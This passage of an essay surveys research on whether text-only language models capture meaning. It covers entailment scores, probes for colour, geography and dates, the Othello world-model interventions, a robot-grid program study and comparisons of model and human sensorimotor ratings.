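| I have two cats | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| I have a cat | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

- Does "I have two cats" entail "I have a cat"? log(0.001/0.10) − log(0.002/0.20) = log 0.01 − log 0.01 = 0, so yes.
- Does "I have a cat" entail "I have two cats"? log(0.02/0.20) − log(0.001/0.10) = log 0.1 − log 0.01 ≈ 2.3, so no.

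A language model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore contain the information that the first sentence entails the second but not the reverse, without anyone having to tell it what a cat is.

An erratum weakened the 2022 result. Entailment always gives a score of zero, but two sentences that nearly contradict each other can also score zero. The theory also assumes a perfect model and writers who never repeat themselves.

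### The test on real models

To see whether the test works without those idealizations, Merrill and colleagues applied it to twelve models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters. They used four collections of 2,490 to 392,702 labelled sentence pairs each. They also wrote smaller sets that isolate one kind of inference, in which "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia". They measured how well the score separated entailed pairs from the rest, using the same kind of scale that Hu and colleagues used for grammaticality.

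On all four large collections, the score separated the pairs better than chance and better than a comparison based only on sentence length, though far from perfectly. According to the theory, entailed pairs should have lower scores, but they had higher ones. These models rate a sentence as a more likely continuation when it follows from the previous one.

Models that predicted text better also separated the pairs better. In Pythia-12b, whose training Scivetti and colleagues also followed, performance on the large collections rose during training. Merrill and colleagues take this as a sign that next-word prediction teaches a partial model of entailment.

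The smaller sets gave mixed results. Sentences with "all" and "some", passives such as "Mia was seen", and pairs like "Liam baked Noah a cake" and "Liam baked a cake" followed the reversed pattern. Sentences with "and" and "or" followed the original theory, and sentences with numbers mostly did too. Anyone using the score on a new pair would therefore need to know in advance which pattern applies.

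### Why people repeat themselves

Merrill and colleagues suspected that writers don't behave as the theory assumes. They searched runs of six consecutive sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources for cases where the first five entailed the sixth, using two classifiers and then checking by hand. The proportion ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one news collection. On a rough estimate of how much information a sentence could otherwise have carried, a Gricean speaker would write an entailed sentence at most about once in 22,000 sentences, which is about a fiftieth of even Wikipedia's rate.

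About 44% of the cases they found were repetitions. One reviewer, whose beer came with a slice of lemon, repeated the point by adding "Not an orange- a lemon". About 36% were summaries or conclusions. One long complaint about watery oysters ended with the reviewer "fairly disappointed in the oysters".

Writers might repeat themselves in case a reader missed something the first time. Merrill and colleagues adapted the test to this behavior by repeating the first sentence several times before the second. The score stayed reversed. The new version separated the pairs better, but padding the text with blank spaces helped nearly as much, so the gain probably came from giving the model more steps to compute.

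Merrill and colleagues prefer to explain the reversal by the way people write explanations. A detailed account makes the conclusion that follows it easier to process, so writers may need little effort to state a conclusion they have just prepared. If this reduction in effort is large enough, entailed sentences become more likely after the sentences that entail them, and the score reverses. An experiment gives the idea some support. They inserted irrelevant sentences, such as "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". In the largest models the score fell as the number of irrelevant sentences grew, which fits the explanation, but results for the smaller models were inconsistent. Merrill and colleagues call the account preliminary and allow that the reversal could come from errors in the models' probabilities rather than from writers' habits.

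The results may also reflect shared subject matter and wording. A sentence that follows from another usually has the same subject and often many of the same words, and language models give high probability to text that stays on its subject. Comparing sentence lengths does not rule this out. Bar-Hillel had the same worry in 1954, that what follows from a sentence and what usually goes with it produce similar patterns in text. The small sets control better for subject and wording, because "I saw James or Olivia" and "I saw James and Olivia" differ in a single word. This is one of the cases in which the original theory did better.

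### Relations between sentences and the things they are about

All these results, positive and negative, concern only whether expressions have the same value or whether one sentence follows from another. The logical language shows how much this leaves out. Suppose T meant false and F meant true, and the meanings of "and" and "or" were swapped. (T and F) = (F or F) would still be correct, and so would every other line of the training data for the language with fixed meanings. The networks would have learned the same thing and scored the same, so their scores can't show that T means "true" to them. This extends Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about the AND-gate to a whole language.

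Ordinary text gives a learner more evidence, because people write sentences down on their own, mostly when they believe them. The learner could use this to work out which sentences count as true, but still not what the words stand for, just as true answers about sums did not show whether "1" meant one or ten.

Merrill and colleagues accept in their 2021 paper that a system with no grounding cannot understand a word if understanding it means identifying the thing it refers to. Their theorems concern Bender and Koller's further claim that such a system could not even emulate understanding. The positive results on that question help the case of Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that relations among concepts make up most of meaning. The results don't show whether "Paris" in a model's output refers to Paris, which on the externalist view depends on the word's history and not on what the model has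 learned.

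## What language models represent about the world, in experiments

Wu and colleagues' networks learned which sentences of a small logical language had the same value, though nothing in their training showed that T meant "true". Ordinary text contains much more information, such as which cities are near each other, which emperor ruled before which, and which colours go together. A network that learns to predict text could therefore arrange its internal vectors roughly as these things are arranged in the world. Researchers have looked for such arrangements by comparing, probing and editing the activity inside trained networks.

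### Comparing, probing and editing

To compare similarities, researchers work out how alike a model's vectors are for every pair of items, do the same for people's judgments or physical measurements, and check whether the two rankings of pairs agree. Suppose that in measured colour, red and orange are the most alike, then orange and green, then red and green. A model also puts red and orange first, but then red and green, perhaps because both words occur near "traffic light". The rankings agree on two of the three possible comparisons between pairs and disagree on one. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement, is then

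tau = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33

Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0. The method fits nothing to the answers, so a good score cannot come from elaborate fitting. But the score shows only that the two arrangements are alike, and the network might never use its arrangement.

Probes test for one particular kind of information. To look for latitude, researchers feed a network the names of many places, record the activity each name produces, and fit a formula that turns activity into latitude. They then try the formula on new names and measure its success by

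R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

If three places have true latitudes of 10, 40 and 70 and the probe predicts 20, 40 and 60, the squared errors add up to 200 and the squared distances from the average add up to 1,800, so R² is 1 − 200/1,800, or about 0.89. Guessing the average every time would give 0. A high score shows that the right formula can extract the information, but the probe may have computed part of it, and the network may not use it. A low score can also mislead, as it did with Wu and colleagues' RoBERTa-type network.

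To test whether a network uses an internal state, researchers edit that state to encode something false, for example that a black disc is white, and check whether the output changes to match. If it does, the network was relying on that state, at least in the cases they tried.

### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the representations of colour words in three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with the positions of the colours in CIELAB, a standard colour space. Its three coordinates run from dark to light, red to green and blue to yellow, and the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. In an earlier study, 51 people had named 330 colour samples. The researchers placed each of the 18 most common colour terms at the average position of the samples that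 people had given that name.

They then took vectors for the same words from the models. They put every colour into the same sentence frames, such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt", so that differences between sentences would not affect the result. BERT's best layer reached a tau of 0.24, meaning that its vectors matched colour space on about 62% of comparisons. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

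So text carries some of the structure of colour. But BERT averaged 0.19 across its layers, while fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23 and one simple table of pointwise mutual information scored 0.17. With a probe that predicted the colour coordinates, the language models scored slightly higher, at 0.76 to 0.78 against 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler methods. Abdou and colleagues call the language models markedly better, which seems overstated given these margins.

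The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. It was worse for words that often occur in fixed combinations, as "red" does in "red tape", where the context gives little information about the colour.

Later models do much better on related tasks, but many of them were also trained on images. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4's ratings of how closely colours are associated with concepts correlate strongly with people's. It attributes this to structure in both language and vision, so the result does not show what a model can learn from text alone.

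### A map of the world

The best-known probing result concerns geography. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2, a family of text-only models, the names of tens of thousands of places, people and works, and fitted probes to the activity at the last token of each name. These are the R² scores on names the probes had not met:

| What the probe predicted | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters |
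|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year in which a historical figure died | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of a newspaper headline | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The scores improved with the size of the model, and more flexible probes did little better than simple ones. Only the New York results were weak, probably because text seldom mentions most of the city's schools, bridges and housing projects.

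Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that their result could arise even if the network represented only which country a place is in. The probe, trained on real coordinates, could learn where each country lies and put every town at its country's centre, so the map would come from the probe rather than the network. To test this, they fitted probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. Errors more than doubled but stayed well below chance level. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong location. They call this weak evidence that the network represents space itself, and concede that a hierarchy of regions might explain it.

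They also found single neurons whose activity followed place or date. In the smaller model, they held one such neuron at a series of values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing this neuron changed the predicted decade in all three cases. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than any probe score, though it covers only a few examples.

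### How much of the map is in the word counts

In 2009, long before Llama-2, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word statistics. They used latent semantic analysis, the method Landauer and Dumais had tried on synonym questions. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result such statistics can account for. He kept their lists of names and their type of probe but replaced Llama-2's activity with fixed word vectors. For names of several words, such as "Lake of the Ozarks", he averaged the words' vectors.

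He also tried vectors from a program that learns one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, which avoids confusing places that share a name. For places and people that have such a vector, the results were:

| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
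| One fixed vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The word vectors contain information about geography because people write differently about different places. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while western ones lie closer to the names of American universities, although none of these words gives a longitude.

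A high R² is also easier to achieve than it seems. Assigning each place the average position of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz fitted probes without data from a whole continent, every kind of vector did worse on that continent than guessing the average of its coordinates would have.

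Llama-2 keeps some of its advantage over fixed vectors. Its typical error on places is less than a third of that of the best fixed vectors, even though those vectors came from Wikipedia, the source of the names, and left no ambiguity about which place a name meant. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activity that identified the country, a new probe could still order places within countries, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.53. Llama-2 therefore seems to represent roughly where places are within a country, as well as which country they are in.

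Barenholtz's comparison shows that word associations already contain a blurred map, as Harris might have expected. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that a model represents anything beyond those associations. The same doubt applies to more elaborate probes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) traces curved paths through the activity of the smaller Llama-2 that follow release dates from 1950 to 2020 and the coordinates of American places. These paths describe the arrangement in more detail, but fixed word vectors might have a similar shape.

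Simple word statistics can also indicate emotions. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows which emotion a character in a story is feeling, even when the writer was told not to name it. Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors, which ignore word order, on stories that another model had written to the same instructions. They picked the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. A story can convey desperation without the word "desperate" by describing a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that changing the model's internal emotion states changed its behaviour. Barenholtz accepts that fixed word vectors cannot address that result.

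### An Othello board

Interventions are easiest to interpret in a small world with known rules. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on records of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only sequences of moves such as "C5", without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move.

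After the network was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. The researchers trained another network without any game that opened with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, so memorizing games does not explain the result.

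The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Simple probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. More flexible probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that simple probes had failed in 2022 because they had been used to identify each disc's colour. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is therefore "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. A simple probe adds up pieces of evidence, and no sum can express that rule. When the researchers used simple probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty"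 instead, the probes were up to 99.6% accurate.

Both teams also changed the network's activity so that a probe would read one square of the board differently. They then worked out which moves would be legal on the altered board and compared these with the network's most probable moves. The table gives the average number of mistakes per position, counting illegal moves the network predicted and legal ones it missed. The middle column compares the network's predictions from before the change with the legal moves on the altered board.

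| Edit | Mistakes without the edit | Mistakes after it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, in positions a game could reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, in positions no game could reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The most convincing evidence comes from positions that no game could reach. The network could not have memorized the right moves for these positions, but it predicted them almost perfectly, as though it had computed them from the board.

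The board explains only part of what the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the right set of legal moves one or more layers before its board became fully correct. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions at that stage, which suggests that the network uses both methods. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes more generally that an approximate match to a world model may explain only part of a system's behaviour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that simple probes can read the board even from a network with a single layer.

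*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of network. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven got the next move wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. When trained instead on about 140,000 games by human players, their error rates were 3% to 14% for one move and 22% to 37% for two. The near-perfect board representation thus depends on a quantity and variety of games that has no obvious equivalent for most subjects people write about.

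### A robot on a grid

In the Othello work, the network was given every move. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested for something the training text left out. Their programs steer a robot around a grid with five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training example had five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The text never showed the grid between two instructions.

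After training on 500,000 examples, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new before-and-after pairs. Its output was repetitive for about the first half of training. Its programs then became varied but were mostly wrong, and in the last quarter accuracy rose from 25% to over 90%. Scivetti and colleagues saw a similar order when their model learned the grammar of "let alone" before its meaning.

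The researchers used probes to read the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction. There was an obvious alternative explanation. The network might merely store a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might learn to carry them out. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the network's activity but changed what the instructions meant, so that "turn right" might now mean "move". They worked out where the robot would have been under the new meanings and trained new probes to find it. If the activity were only a list, a probe should learn one set of meanings as easily as another. The percentages are for combined accuracy on the three features:

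| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Real meanings were always easier to extract than altered ones, so the network's activity seems to fit the real meanings better. But the most flexible probe lost only 6.2 points when all the meanings changed, which suggests that it could compute much of the meaning itself instead of reading it from the activity. Swapping left and right also caused only a small loss, but this is less of a problem because the swap mostly turns the robot's path into its mirror image. Jin and Rinard did not edit the network's activity and check its output, so their experiment, unlike the Othello edits, does not show that the network uses what the probes found.

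The experiment bears on Bender and Koller's concession about code with tests, which they limited to a learner designed to interpret the tests. This network was not designed to do so, and received the grids as more symbols to predict. The grids still showed what each program did from beginning to end, which ordinary writing seldom does so systematically.

### What people sense and what models predict

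A board or a grid consists entirely of relations that a record of moves can convey. Text might not convey smells, textures and movements as fully. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains how comparing text-only models with models that have some connection to perception could help settle whether grounding matters. If both kinds of model represent a concept alike, there is little reason to think that the connection matters for that concept. If they differ, they cannot be equally good models of the mind, and data from people should show which is better.

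Early results suggested that language models can learn about perception from text. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues published a study in which GPT models judged how similar two sensory stimuli were from text descriptions alone. The models' judgments correlated with people's in all six domains tested, including pitch, loudness and taste, and reproduced the colour wheel. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, showed no improvement specific to vision.

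*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), the largest comparison, found clearer limits. It used about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. Seven of the ratings, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture a thing is, were not about a particular sense or movement. Six covered how far people experience the thing through each sense, and five covered how far they experience it through actions of the legs, hands, mouth, torso and head. "Flower" might score high for smell and low for the torso.

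The researchers gave the same instructions to two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and two models also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. For most of the seven general ratings, the models' answers correlated above 0.5 with people's average answers. The correlations were significantly weaker for ratings of the senses and movements.

They then compared each model with individual people, using agreement between people as the standard. The table gives the number of ratings on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agree with each other.

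| Model | Training | General ratings (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human standard on any sense or movement, and neither did Gemini, even though it was trained on images.

Words can match on one rating and still differ overall. "Pasta" and "roses" both have a smell, but people consider pasta much more similar to noodles than to roses. Xu and colleagues therefore also combined each word's ratings within a group into a vector, and compared the similarities between words in people's and models' ratings. On this measure, agreement between people and models fell less regularly from general to sensory to movement ratings than the headline result suggests. For the two OpenAI models, agreement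 was only slightly lower on the senses than on the general ratings, but much lower on movement. For the two Google models, it was much lower on both, with no significant difference between senses and movement.

### What images add

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of training on images by checking whether the image-trained model in each pair improved most on ratings connected with sight. In people's ratings, how easy a thing is to picture has a correlation of 0.69 with how much they experience it by sight, while how much they experience it by taste has almost no correlation with sight. The strength of each rating's connection with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

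This is suggestive, but the models differ in more than whether they were trained on images. The companies have not published the details of their training, and GPT-4 is stronger than GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Images also cannot be the whole explanation, because in the same study GPT-4 improved more on taste than on vision, and pictures of food do not show how it tastes. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell short of the agreement between people by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05. A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice, once with images and once without.

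Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, accept the study as evidence that language alone gives a limited picture of concepts tied closely to the body. They propose extending it to models that learn from sounds or smells, because the senses may not contribute equally. They also ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a great deal, learning from words would be harder to distinguish from learning from the senses.

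The gap may partly reflect how researchers ask for the ratings. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu, Conde, Reviriego and Brysbaert in which models gave substantially better ratings after extra training on some of the human ratings. The improvement alone doesn't show whether the training brought out knowledge the models already had or supplied knowledge that came from people's bodily experience.

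Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may be weak on movement either because people rarely describe how their bodies move, so the text lacks the information, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. Latent semantic analysis also lacked information about aardvarks when the word appeared only in lists. Studies have found that people born blind have concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people, which suggests that language can convey a good deal about a missing sense. But blind people learn language while touching, hearing and moving among things, which a text-only model does not do.

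All four models are now several generations old, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-3.5 and PaLM did well at rating how pleasant a word is and poorly at rating what the mouth or hands do with the thing it names. That pattern is probably the most important finding for the debate about text.

### Whether text and images lead to the same place

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a hypothesis that predicts such gaps will shrink. They suggested that networks trained in different ways, on text or on pictures, represent things more and more alike as they improve, because the same world lies behind all the data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

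To test whether language and vision models represent the world in similar ways, Huh and colleagues gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. They then compared each item's nearest neighbours, much as Grindrod and colleagues proposed for words. For example, they checked whether the captions nearest to one about a lighthouse belonged to the pictures nearest to the lighthouse photograph. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models. But the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was a strong match with some noise or a weak match.

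Even a higher score would need a check like the one Barenholtz applied to maps. Two models could share neighbours because both sort items into broad groups, such as buildings, animals and sports, without being similar in any finer detail. People also choose the photographs and the captions, so the similarity between models may reflect what interests people rather than how the world is arranged.

Huh and colleagues limit the claim to information that words and pictures share. For example, a caption can leave out the exact shade of the sea, and a photograph cannot show that a lighthouse closed in 1970. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to expect text-only models to learn what people never write down, and the weak results on the senses and movement are compatible with it.

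Yuan and Søgaard found a closer match among their seven Othello networks. They aligned the networks' internal states using a technique that had matched word vectors from different languages without a dictionary, and report up to 99% accuracy. They regard this as a counterexample to Harnad and to Bender and Koller, because a network trained only on moves could identify the right positions on a board. However, the technique matched the networks' states only with each other, and all seven had learned from the same games. The result shows that the networks arrived at a common structure, but not that they connected it to a physical board.

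### Relations, perception and reference

The best evidence that text-only training captures meaning concerns relations between concepts. The vectors for colours, cities and emotions are arranged partly like the things themselves. The Othello edits go further, because changing one disc in the network's internal representation of the board changed its predictions of legal moves accordingly. This is close to an inference from one fact to another, which is the kind of relation a theory of conceptual role needs. The evidence from large language models is less complete, since most of it concerns similarity, and fixed word vectors can account for much of that.

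Results on perceptual content are mixed. GPT-3.5 could often predict how people rate words, but it did not match their sensory ratings. Even a perfect match would not prove that a model represents perceptual content, because it could learn from text that people experience roses strongly through smell, and rate the word accordingly, without having any state that corresponds to the smell. Training on images may give models something closer to such a state for sight.

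None of these methods can settle whether a language model refers to things in the world. Giving the 60 playable squares other names would leave the network with the same internal board, as with swapping T and F in the logical language. Rhee argues that relations among words could give a language model a connection to the world, rather than substitute for one, because people's dealings with the world shaped those relations. Whether this inherited connection amounts to reference still depends on facts about the people as well as the relations. In 2012 Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, a place that does not exist.
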